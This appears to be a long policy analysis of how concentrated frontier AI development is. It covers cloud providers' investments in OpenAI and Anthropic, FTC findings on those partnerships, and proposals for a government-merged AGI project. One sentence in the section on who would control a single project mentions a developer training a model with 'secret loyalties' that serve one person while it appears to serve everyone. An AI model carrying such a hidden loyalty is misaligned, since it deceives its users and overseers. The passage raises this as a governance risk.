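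Employees who leave a frontier AI developer can found a new one that competes with it. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and within about five years their company was competing with OpenAI for the lead. Such founders bring practical knowledge and a reputation that attracts investors, but they still need an enormous amount of compute, which they usually have to get from a larger company.

### Why cloud companies want several developers

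Cloud providers have commercial reasons to supply that compute to more than one developer. A provider that offered only one company's models would be in a weak position to negotiate with that company, and would lose customers who preferred another model. Offering many companies' models also means the provider can make money whichever developer is ahead.

In July 2026 an analyst asked Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, whether the company needed a leading model of its own. "There is not going to be one model to rule the world," he replied, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion*. He expected different models to lead at different times. Amazon has a large financial interest in that outcome. Its Bedrock service sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others, and customers spent more on it in the second quarter than in all previous quarters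 combined. Amazon's profit for the quarter also included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from its investments in Anthropic, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. Jassy still plans to keep building a frontier model at Amazon, partly to control costs and push prices down, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*.

Nadella made a similar forecast at Davos in January 2026, saying that AI adoption would not depend on one dominant model provider, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026). By June he sounded less sure, writing that society would not tolerate a few models taking all the value from other industries. He presumably would not have given this warning unless he thought it could happen. The Decoder contrasts it with his statement in March 2025 that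 models were becoming commodities.

Nadella's alternative is a "frontier ecosystem" in which every organisation builds systems that learn from its own data. The Next Web's *Microsoft's Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* treats the idea as a commercial counter-pitch. Microsoft sells the tools for building these systems, but it also has financial ties to several AI developers. In *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Lu (2026) writes that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026 and has invested in Anthropic and Mistral.

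The self-interest of these two executives is also a reason to take their forecasts seriously, since Amazon and Microsoft can afford to keep a struggling developer in business. But a cloud provider would need only two or three good suppliers to get most of the bargaining power it wants.

### The objection from complementary assets

Azoulay and colleagues base their forecast of a concentrated market on the economist David Teece's 1986 account of who profits from innovation. In that account, profits depend on control of both the knowledge and the complementary assets, meaning whatever else a company needs to turn an invention into something people will buy. For example, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate synthetic insulin because of their brands and distribution, more than two decades after the patents on its formulation expired.

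Azoulay and colleagues identify six of these assets in AI: computing infrastructure for training, the capacity to run models for customers, private training data, user feedback, safety procedures, and the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. A large company can combine its capacity to run models with its own browser or messaging app. User feedback can improve a model and so attract more users. The researchers warn that strict safety rules could strengthen incumbents, much as Europe's privacy law increased concentration among web service providers.

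Newcomers may then end up like the makers of smartphone apps, numerous but dependent on the platform's owner. After Meta's Llama model leaked in March 2023, for example, universities and start-ups released a series of variants within a month, and by the end of the year 30% of new language models from such groups were based on Llama or its descendants. Yet closed models still take about 96% of revenue, even though open ones are often cheaper, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence*.

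The best reply is that a developer can rent much of what it lacks. Anthropic reached the frontier without a cloud business, a browser or a phone of its own. It bought compute from several companies and sold its models partly through their clouds. Owners of complementary assets can exclude a newcomer only if all of them refuse to deal with it, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for developers' business. Even OpenAI's close tie to Microsoft has loosened. Lu reports that an April 2026 agreement let OpenAI offer its models on other platforms. Azoulay and colleagues also concede that technical change can make an asset less valuable, and that companies not yet founded could lead the industry.

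Renting chips lets a developer enter the market, but it only partly answers the objection, because a cloud provider with scarce chips can demand shares, exclusivity or a long commitment in return. Control over complementary assets may therefore threaten a developer's independence even when its survival is not at risk.

### Many products from few developers

Products can compete fiercely even if few developers train frontier models. Suppose supplier C, in the earlier example, stops training models and builds on B's open weights instead. The business can still move its tasks when A raises its price, so A still loses money by raising it. But only A and B now decide what the next generation of models will be like.

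Open models show a similar pattern. Azoulay and colleagues hoped that a "rogue" technology giant, most likely Meta, would give its models away to strengthen its other products, and so keep the market open. Much of that role has passed to Alibaba. Its Qwen models were the basis for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026, according to figures that Sequoia Capital cites. A wide variety of products now depends on Alibaba continuing to publish its models.

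Competition among products can also reduce the number of frontier developers. Easy switching pushes the market towards Bertrand competition, in which developers cannot recover what they spent on training, and distillation adds to the pressure. Customers might have little reason to notice that fewer laboratories were training new models, because they would still see low prices and a growing choice of apps. Breakaway laboratories and funding from cloud providers work against this decline, but the terms of that funding can limit the independence of developers that rely on it.

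## The case that governments will merge the leading developers

Even if the market can support several frontier developers, a government could merge them. Some writers predict that the United States will do so for national security, and others recommend it. The two claims need separate treatment because a merger could be likely without being desirable, or the reverse. Both concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do every kind of mental work at least as well as people, and the far more capable "superintelligence" that might follow it.

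### The prediction

The best-known prediction came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that he expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

In his account, AI first becomes too important to ignore, earning large technology companies more than $100 billion a year. A scare follows, perhaps because a model helps novices make a biological weapon or hack critical systems, or because officials discover that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading laboratories. Officials in Washington start to ask whether they need a new version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The laboratories agree, more or less "voluntarily", to merge. Congress pays for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure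 site.

Aschenbrenner expects the government to react late and then very quickly, as it did to Covid in March 2020, when Congress approved spending worth more than a tenth of national income within weeks. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Albert Einstein warned the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and full-scale work did not begin until December 1941.

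Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast has held up, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed an annualised $100 billion in 2026. The leading American developers remain separate companies, but he did not expect the mood in Washington to change until 2026 or 2027, so it is too early to call him wrong.

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a more hesitant government. The leading American developer is an invented company called OpenBrain. Early in 2027 a White House memo lists the president's options, up to full nationalisation, and advisers from the technology industry talk him out of drastic action. Chinese spies then steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. The government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and requires clearances for everyone who works on its models. By August AI is doing most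 AI research, and officials draw up a plan to take data centres from rival American companies and give them to OpenBrain if China threatens to catch up.

In the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute and other American companies have 50%. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share to 50%, so its American rivals would lose three-fifths of their compute. They would keep their owners and staff, but OpenBrain would have two and a half times as much compute as all of them together. Frontier development would consolidate even though no companies had merged. China goes further and devotes almost all its compute to one company, DeepCent.

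TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025) describes two endings. In the one where the US slows down, it centralises compute and brings outside overseers into OpenBrain. The resulting superintelligence answers to a committee of company leaders and officials.

This plan is simplest when one company is clearly ahead. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. In a race that close, the government would have to choose one company or bring several together, and the losers would have good reason to fight the decision.

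The plan's legal basis is the Defense Production Act. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains that the act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities, and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. A government might be able to stop frontier training everywhere else by reserving the largest data centres for its own project, without buying any developers.

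### The recommendation

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, officially backed the idea in November 2024. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

The proposal was milder than its name suggests. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for "leading" AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX" priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill a project's orders first. It did not ask any companies to merge, but a smaller developer could still lose out if the programme's contractors always got chips first.

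Others put more weight on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how to set up such a programme, argues that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. It also warns that a national project would be hard to establish and protect.

A few proposals would extend the merger across borders. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores an AGI project run jointly by several governments. One note in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty and tentatively favours the idea, although its author does not plan to pursue the research. Aschenbrenner wants a smaller alliance of democracies to build superintelligence and share its peaceful benefits with countries that give up their own projects. Either arrangement would reduce the number of national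 projects as well as companies.

### Security, racing and pooled compute

Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand a full Chinese espionage campaign without strict staff vetting, physical protection for data centres and help from US intelligence agencies. If security is that difficult, one laboratory seems easier to protect than five.

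The research organisation Forethought tested this and other arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It accepts that one project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. But one project would be a more tempting target, and a very large one might have as many staff and buildings to protect as the separate companies had.

A simple calculation shows how these effects compete. Suppose that five laboratories each have a 10% chance of losing their weights in a given year, and that the thefts are independent. The chance that at least one of them loses its weights is

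1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

A merged laboratory with the same defences would start with a 10% chance of theft. Merging would increase the risk only if the more valuable target attracted enough extra effort to push that chance above 41%. The real gap is probably smaller because the thefts are less independent than this assumes, since spies who break into one company can often use the same method on the next. A single project would also leave no second laboratory to fall back on after sabotage, or to notice a flaw that the project's own researchers had missed.

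However, governments can protect companies without merging them. Forethought expects that the US could provide strong security for several projects or require them to have it. The risk of theft is therefore a better argument for government protection than for a merger, unless that protection needs people or facilities too scarce to share among several projects.

Competition between laboratories creates a second danger, because a company that fears a rival's next release has a reason to cut safety testing. A single national project would have no domestic rival. Forethought agrees that merging would reduce this pressure, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still race one another, and regulation could slow companies that stayed separate. Unlike a monopolist, rivals also have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research.

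Pooling compute could also help the US move faster and build a longer lead over China. The US could then use some of that lead to pause at the most dangerous stage. But merging just the five developers with the most compute would probably pool less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest would have to come from cloud providers and other owners.

China would probably respond, perhaps by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A large government project might also be slow and bureaucratic. If Congress had created it to beat China, politicians might find it very hard to order a pause. Forethought could not determine whether one project would make the international race better or worse, but guessed that the race would intensify.

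### Who would control a single project

Aschenbrenner's political argument is that democracies put their most powerful weapons under elected governments, and that superintelligence would be such a weapon. He thinks leaving it to companies would be like giving chief executives their own nuclear arsenals. He writes that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments, whereas AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested. The journalist Spencer Ackerman reaches a similar conclusion from the left, arguing in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction.

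The nuclear precedent is less reassuring than Aschenbrenner suggests. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) points out that an American president alone can order a nuclear launch. Members of Congress have proposed limits on that power, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with it. Gibbons also worries about individual chief executives deciding when to release powerful models. But a merger that copied the nuclear chain of command would put one person in charge of decisions that several company heads now make separately. Aschenbrenner does want more oversight than the original Manhattan Project had, with a role for Congress and Senate confirmation of key officials.

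Forethought leans against a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing laboratories employ people with the skill and the motive to expose a rival's misconduct. They also have to sell their best models or lose customers, which gives the public access to advanced AI. A sole developer could keep its strongest system for itself, and could more easily hide "secret loyalties" in a model by training it to serve a particular person while appearing to serve everyone. A president can work closely with only a few organisations, so a single project would tend to become part of the government instead of a check on it.

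Laws could require the project to sell access and submit to outside scrutiny. Forethought considers such safeguards weaker than competition, because a government could repeal them, while a company that stops serving its customers loses money. Its best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good, though with little confidence. It would reconsider if several projects proved impossible to secure, or if somebody designed convincing limits on a single project.

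Forethought and Aschenbrenner both assume that the first superintelligence will bring enormous power. If AI is more like electricity, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a single project would be less necessary and less dangerous, and the ordinary economic costs of a monopoly would matter more.

### Competition and innovation

Adam Thierer concentrates on those costs in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will succeed, and that market competition among many companies reveals it. If the government owned or co-owned AI developers, officials would have to decide which companies and ideas to support. They might choose badly, because some of today's leading developers were unknown to the public a few years ago. For example, a government that merged the best laboratories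 at the start of 2023 could not have included xAI, which did not exist yet.

Thierer also expects companies to put more effort into pleasing officials and less into improving their products. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to equate the public interest with the interests of the companies they already regulate. Kahn later ran the agency that set American airline routes and fares, and concluded that the government should abolish it. By this reasoning, state control could reduce the number of developers even without a government-ordered merger, because officials would protect existing companies from newcomers.

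Thierer's history of airlines and broadcasting supports his warning about long-term regulation better than a prediction about a short emergency project. He says little about the theft of model weights, which is central to the argument for such a project. He also worries that officials would use their influence to shape what models tell the public, a risk that would be greater if people had no independent model to use.

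### How far the Manhattan Project comparison holds

The comparison with the atomic bomb has spread well beyond Aschenbrenner and the Commission. Gibbons notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Several other writers have identified differences between AI and the bomb that bear directly on a merger.

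One difference between the Manhattan Project and AI is ownership. According to an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, companies such as DuPont and Chrysler worked on the bomb as contractors, but the federal government was in charge. Poneman (2024) writes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the leading organisations, intellectual property and investment in AI are private. In an essay for Caixin, the historian Adam Tooze traces AI to the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising. The government could assemble a project in 1942 largely by hiring scientists, but today it would have to buy, persuade or compel companies with shareholders.

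Those companies also have customers, which the atomic bomb project did not. Revenue from customers gives the companies money to resist a merger, and serving them would make the project's task harder, since it would have to keep supporting millions of users or cut them off. A Lawfare article rejects the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" and predicts that it will be useful across many fields. If that is right, a country that kept its best AI at a secret site would gain less than one that used it widely.

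Knowledge is also harder to gather in one place, because it has already spread through published research, open weights and staff at competing companies. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* reports that experts in a forecasting exercise doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, partly because talent is so dispersed. Governments also don't take over every technology that armies need. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, gives electricity, steel and computing as examples of essential technologies that remained mostly private, with the state as a customer.

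Defenders of the comparison can accept most of this. Aschenbrenner does not expect the government to own everything, and he calls the arrangement he expects "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction. He adds that developers now keep their most important methods secret, so knowledge may be less dispersed than it was. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, concludes that historical analogies can inform policy even when the technologies differ. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds that the bomb's makers justified dangerous work with arguments very similar to those AI developers use now.

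These replies make the Manhattan Project a reasonable guide to how governments and scientists behave when they fear a rival, but they give much less support to the claim that the government would need to merge its suppliers. Aschenbrenner himself mentions a different model from the same war. Boeing developed the B-29 bomber, a project that cost more than the atomic bomb, and remained a private company that later built airliners.

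### Control without a merger

Thierer calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalisation and counts profit-sharing and share stakes among the "soft" forms. Soft forms can still affect particular company decisions. For example, Thierer reports that the Trump administration used special rights in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Soft proposals for AI in 2026 included a 50% public stake in the largest companies.

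Ownership and merger are separate choices. A state could own five developers and let them compete, or leave all five privately owned and allow only one to train frontier models. The table shows how several arrangements would affect five independent developers.

| Arrangement | Owners | Teams training frontier models | Who makes the main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State buys and merges all five | The state | 1 | The state |
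| State buys all five but keeps them apart | The state | 5 | The state, if it chooses to intervene |
| State takes half of each company | The state and private investors | 5 | Five companies, subject to the state's votes |
| State gives most rivals' compute to one developer | Five sets of private owners | Probably 1 | That developer and its government overseers |
| State signs defence contracts with all five | Five sets of private owners | 5 | Five companies, within the contracts |

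If a state owned half of each developer, competition could still weaken, because the state would gain little when one developer won customers from another.

The US usually directs private companies through defence contracts. Aschenbrenner suggests that the AI project's relationship with the Pentagon could resemble those of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. But these are separate companies that compete for contracts, so his example fits close state direction better than a merger. Operation Warp Speed, the US Covid vaccine programme, also funded several companies because nobody knew which vaccine would work.

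Forethought makes the same distinction in its reply to people who consider centralisation inevitable. It expects the government to become heavily involved in AGI, but thinks the government could do so through contracts and partnerships if it preferred. It also doubts that costs alone would leave a single project, because two could survive if revenue were more than double the cost of training. The Cournot formula requires revenue of four times the fixed cost, and the rough figures for 2026 meet that stricter condition too.

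Other designs would centralise only part of the work. Forethought suggests a single project that trains and tests base models, then lets many private companies adapt and sell them. That would preserve competition among products but leave one frontier developer. Alternatively, several independent developers could continue to train their own models but need a central body's approval before making a much more capable one, so the government could stop any of them from getting far ahead of the others.

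Contracts, security rules and approvals could give a government much of what it wants from a merger, but they would not combine the country's best researchers and most of its chips in a single training effort. A government would therefore be most likely to insist on a merger if it believed its developers were falling behind a foreign rival because compute was split among them.

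## Whether cloud investors control the developers they fund

The US government has mostly had little direct involvement with AI developers, while three cloud providers have become their shareholders and suppliers. By November 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all owned shares in Anthropic and rented it computing power. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. All three also build their own models. If their investments gave them control over the developers' research and releases, there would be fewer independent frontier developers than the number of brands suggests.

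### One dollar in a cloud partnership

In a cloud partnership, a cloud provider invests in an AI developer, which commits to buying the provider's compute. Much of the investment therefore returns to the provider as revenue. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) calls this "circular spending".

Suppose a provider pays $1 for new shares in a developer, and the developer spends that dollar on the provider's cloud. Supplying the service costs the provider 60 cents, mostly for chips and power. The provider books $1 of revenue and 40 cents of gross profit. It records the shares as an asset, so buying them does not reduce its profit. In cash, the provider has paid out $1.60 and received $1, so the shares cost it 60 cents.

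If the developer goes bankrupt, the provider loses those 60 cents but can rent the chips to somebody else. One provider wrote in an internal document that the FTC obtained that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. If the developer's value doubles, the provider can report another dollar of profit without selling a share. The deal is less attractive when chips are scarce, because another customer would have paid $1 for the same service, so the shares cost the provider the full dollar.

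Amazon's first deal with Anthropic came close to this example. Amazon invested $4 billion under a September 2023 agreement, and Anthropic committed to spending the same amount on Amazon's cloud over five years. One of the companies in the FTC's study said publicly that it negotiated investments and cloud contracts separately, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked.

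Circular spending can make demand for compute look stronger than it is, because the investor funds the purchases. This matters less once a developer has enough customers. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so revenue covered nearly all its operating costs, including compute. Its net loss that quarter was much larger, so most of it must have come from items outside the company's operations.

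### What FTC staff found in three partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to hand over information about their partnerships. Staff published their findings a year later, based on documents submitted up to September 2024. They withheld many names to protect trade secrets, so it is often unclear which partnership a contract term belongs to.

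The providers' financial rights went beyond shares. Press reports indicated that all three partnerships gave the provider part of the developer's revenue, in some cases including revenue from models the developer sold directly to its own customers. Microsoft was also entitled to a share of OpenAI's profits, up to a reported cap of $92 billion. Some of the companies had considered having the provider eventually buy its partner outright, but others were less keen.

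At least one partnership gave the provider's executives a right to be consulted, and at least one required the developer to give advance notice of important decisions. Staff noted that providers had used such rights to varying degrees. A right to be consulted is weak by itself, since the developer can ignore the advice.

At least one contract included a stricter term, on "parity". The developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for itself to attract customers. Such a term does not restrict research, but it reduces the developer's control over release.

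The providers also gained commercial and technical information about their partners. One saw weekly revenue figures, and another described its partnership as a multi-year "crystal ball" for planning chips and data centres. Several had access to technical secrets, such as how the developer trained its models, and engineers from one company could work inside the other. One provider planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete.

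Developers got discounts, technical support and access to the providers' business customers in return. But leaving a provider could be slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its software to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. A developer that adapts its models to Amazon's or Google's own chips would also have to replace those chips if it left, because at the time of the study the two companies offered them only for rent through their clouds.

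Other developers could lose out as well. In 2023 one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and were unable to sign long contracts. Staff did not find out whether this had improved.

FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak, joined by fellow commissioner Andrew Ferguson, supported publishing the findings but dissented from the section on possible effects on competition. In her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), she urged the agency to act cautiously because its decisions affect companies' incentives, and she suggested studying whether contracts between cloud providers and developers restrict free speech. She gave few reasons of her own for the dissent and referred readers to Ferguson's statement. Her objection did not concern the description of the contracts, and FTC staff wrote that they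 had not assessed whether the partnerships harmed competition or broke the law.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built solely for OpenAI's use. The two companies confirmed that the cloud arrangement was exclusive when they extended their partnership in January 2023. One director sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. OpenAI still made its own decisions about research, but could not go to another cloud provider if Microsoft offered too few chips or charged too much for them.

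In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, under a largely new board. The FTC report quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, telling an interviewer during the crisis that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation."

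The crisis is the best evidence that an investor can have great influence without votes. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and the chips to run it, so employees could threaten to leave and expect to continue their work at Microsoft. But Microsoft could not have reversed Altman's dismissal alone, and its offer to hire the employees was effective only because so many of them wanted him back. Microsoft later took a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board and gave it up in July 2024 as competition authorities examined the partnership.

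Microsoft's position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider ended in stages. In January 2025, Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, so OpenAI could order elsewhere if Microsoft declined. Microsoft lost that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business and Microsoft received a stake of about 27%. OpenAI also committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services, in effect in exchange for the freedom to use other suppliers.

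The two companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider (OpenAI, 2026), although new products still come to Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. Under the October terms, those payments would have stopped once an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, but they no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress.

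Microsoft therefore gave up its power to keep OpenAI away from competitors but kept most of its income. It also kept much of the protection Nadella described in 2023, because it can use OpenAI's models until 2032 even if relations break down.

That income is now so large that Microsoft depends on OpenAI too. By June 2026, Lu reports, Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. In the year to that month, it received $24.1 billion from OpenAI, which Lu estimates was about 70% of its AI revenue, and OpenAI still owed it another $6 billion. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue between July and September 2026, about 11% of the total and more than Xbox brought in. Microsoft has started to hedge by releasing seven models of its own in June and investing in Anthropic.

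OpenAI has found other suppliers and another large investor, Amazon, which announced a $50 billion investment in February 2026. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of compute contracts signed by OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. It also counts $248 billion of Amazon contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic together. Anthropic's minimum commitment is $110 billion of that, which leaves roughly $138 billion for OpenAI.

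OpenAI's compute contracts are now about as concentrated as if it had three suppliers of equal size. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for its compute was 10,000 when Microsoft was the only supplier. The index is around 3,200 for the contracts on AIStockWire's list, of which Oracle has about 41%, Microsoft 34% and Amazon 19%. These contracts are for future capacity, so OpenAI may still depend more on Microsoft for the chips it uses today.

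### Anthropic's shareholders and suppliers

Anthropic began spreading its business among rival cloud providers earlier. By early 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion in it and Google $2.55 billion. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Amazon was investing another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more to follow. In return, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. It was already using more than a million Amazon Trainium2 chips.

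Google agreed in 2026 to invest up to $40 billion more in Anthropic. It can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia had joined as investors in November 2025. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Microsoft promised up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services.

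Anthropic's next supplier was SpaceX, which also owns the rival developer xAI. In a May 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was renting chips in SpaceX's Colossus 1 and 2 data centres. According to the investment firm InterCapital, the first contract was worth up to $45 billion, and either side could end it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore leave if demand fell, but SpaceX could also take back the chips while Anthropic still needed them. *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by October, SpaceX was due to receive more of Anthropic's money than Amazon or Microsoft.

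Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Amazon then held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The two had invested about $51 billion in total, and their shares were worth roughly $308 billion at the offer price.

Amazon's percentage stake in Anthropic understates its financial interest because it also holds notes that it can convert into shares, though only while its stake is at or below 12%. Converting all of them would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6% and reduce Google's to about 12%, giving the two more than a third of the company. Google's contract has a similar limit. Google would have received a note instead of the excess shares if its latest $10 billion purchase had taken its stake above an agreed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects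 Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

All of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N shares, which carry no votes but have the same financial rights as the shares the public can buy. A Class N share generally gains a vote only when its owner sells it to an unconnected buyer.

Anthropic's founders and a trust control the company, rather than its cloud investors. A company formed by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, according to Anthropic's registration statement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

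The founders' share of the vote protects Anthropic from its investors more than Amazon's and Google's lack of votes does. Even if each of Amazon's and Google's shares carried one vote, all shareholders other than the founders' company would together have only 49.9% of the vote. Amazon and Google, with 28% of the stock, would have about 14%. They would need the founders' consent to win a general vote, and they would not choose most of the board.

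### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic's supply contracts bind it more tightly than its shareholders do. It must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) also reports a minimum of $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Spread evenly, the payments to Google and Amazon alone come to more than $27 billion a year.

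AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Anthropic can end its three big cloud contracts if a supplier seriously breaches the terms and does not fix the breach. OpenAI has not published its terms, so its contracts may be just as binding.

Some suppliers also lend Anthropic the money to pay them. Broadcom, which makes chips with Google, will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of quarterly rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. Anthropic gets chips now without using up its cash, but a $1 billion rent bill left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. Amazon has a separate credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

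Anthropic may also be less free than its large number of suppliers suggests. Part of the capacity it gets through Broadcom uses Google's chip design, the TPU. If that design had a fault, or if Google stopped developing it, several contracts could be affected at once. Anthropic is better protected than a developer that uses only one kind of chip, because it also runs its models on Trainium and Nvidia processors.

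The same cloud companies bring in many of Anthropic's customers. Their marketplaces accounted for 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 47% in 2025 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026. The cloud companies bill the customers, keep a fee and can see some of Anthropic's prices and terms. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies may use what they learn to improve their own models, and may give scarce chips to their own teams or to other developers they have invested in.

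### Votes, exclusivity and supply

An investor with enough votes can replace the managers who make a developer's other decisions. Exclusivity gives a cloud provider narrower power and mainly helps it get better terms. A supplier with neither votes nor exclusivity can still delay deliveries or refuse to reschedule a debt, but it cannot normally tell researchers what to study.

The table compares the three main partnerships. The last row shows how many dollars of compute the developer must buy for each dollar the provider has invested.

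| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in late 2026 | About 27% | 14.6%, without votes | 13.4%, without votes |
| Exclusivity | Ended in stages in 2025 and 2026 | None; Amazon is the "primary" cloud provider | None |
| Money invested | $11.9bn by June 2026 | About $18bn | About $33bn |
| Compute the developer must buy | $250bn | At least $110bn | At least $121.3bn |
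| Compute per dollar invested | $21 | $6 | $4 |

Amazon's 2023 deal with Anthropic required Anthropic to spend $1 for each dollar invested. Investors' stakes have not grown nearly as fast as the compute commitments. In June 2026, Fortune put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens in percentage terms. Google's stake fell slightly between then and November, even though Google bought another $10 billion of shares.

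There is a good case that growth has made the developers less dependent on their investors. A small laboratory needs one rich backer and has to accept its terms. By 2025, OpenAI was such a valuable customer that it could renegotiate exclusivity, and Oracle, Amazon and others competed for its orders. Anthropic sold its models on the three largest clouds and bought chips from competing companies. No single investor could shut either developer down by refusing to renew a contract, although the loss could hurt the developer for a year or more.

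The providers depend on these customers, which gives them a reason to treat the customers reasonably. In documents the FTC collected, one provider expected to resell a failed partner's capacity, which was realistic when commitments were a few billion dollars. Microsoft would find it much harder to replace a customer that supplies a ninth of its revenue and has promised to spend $250 billion.

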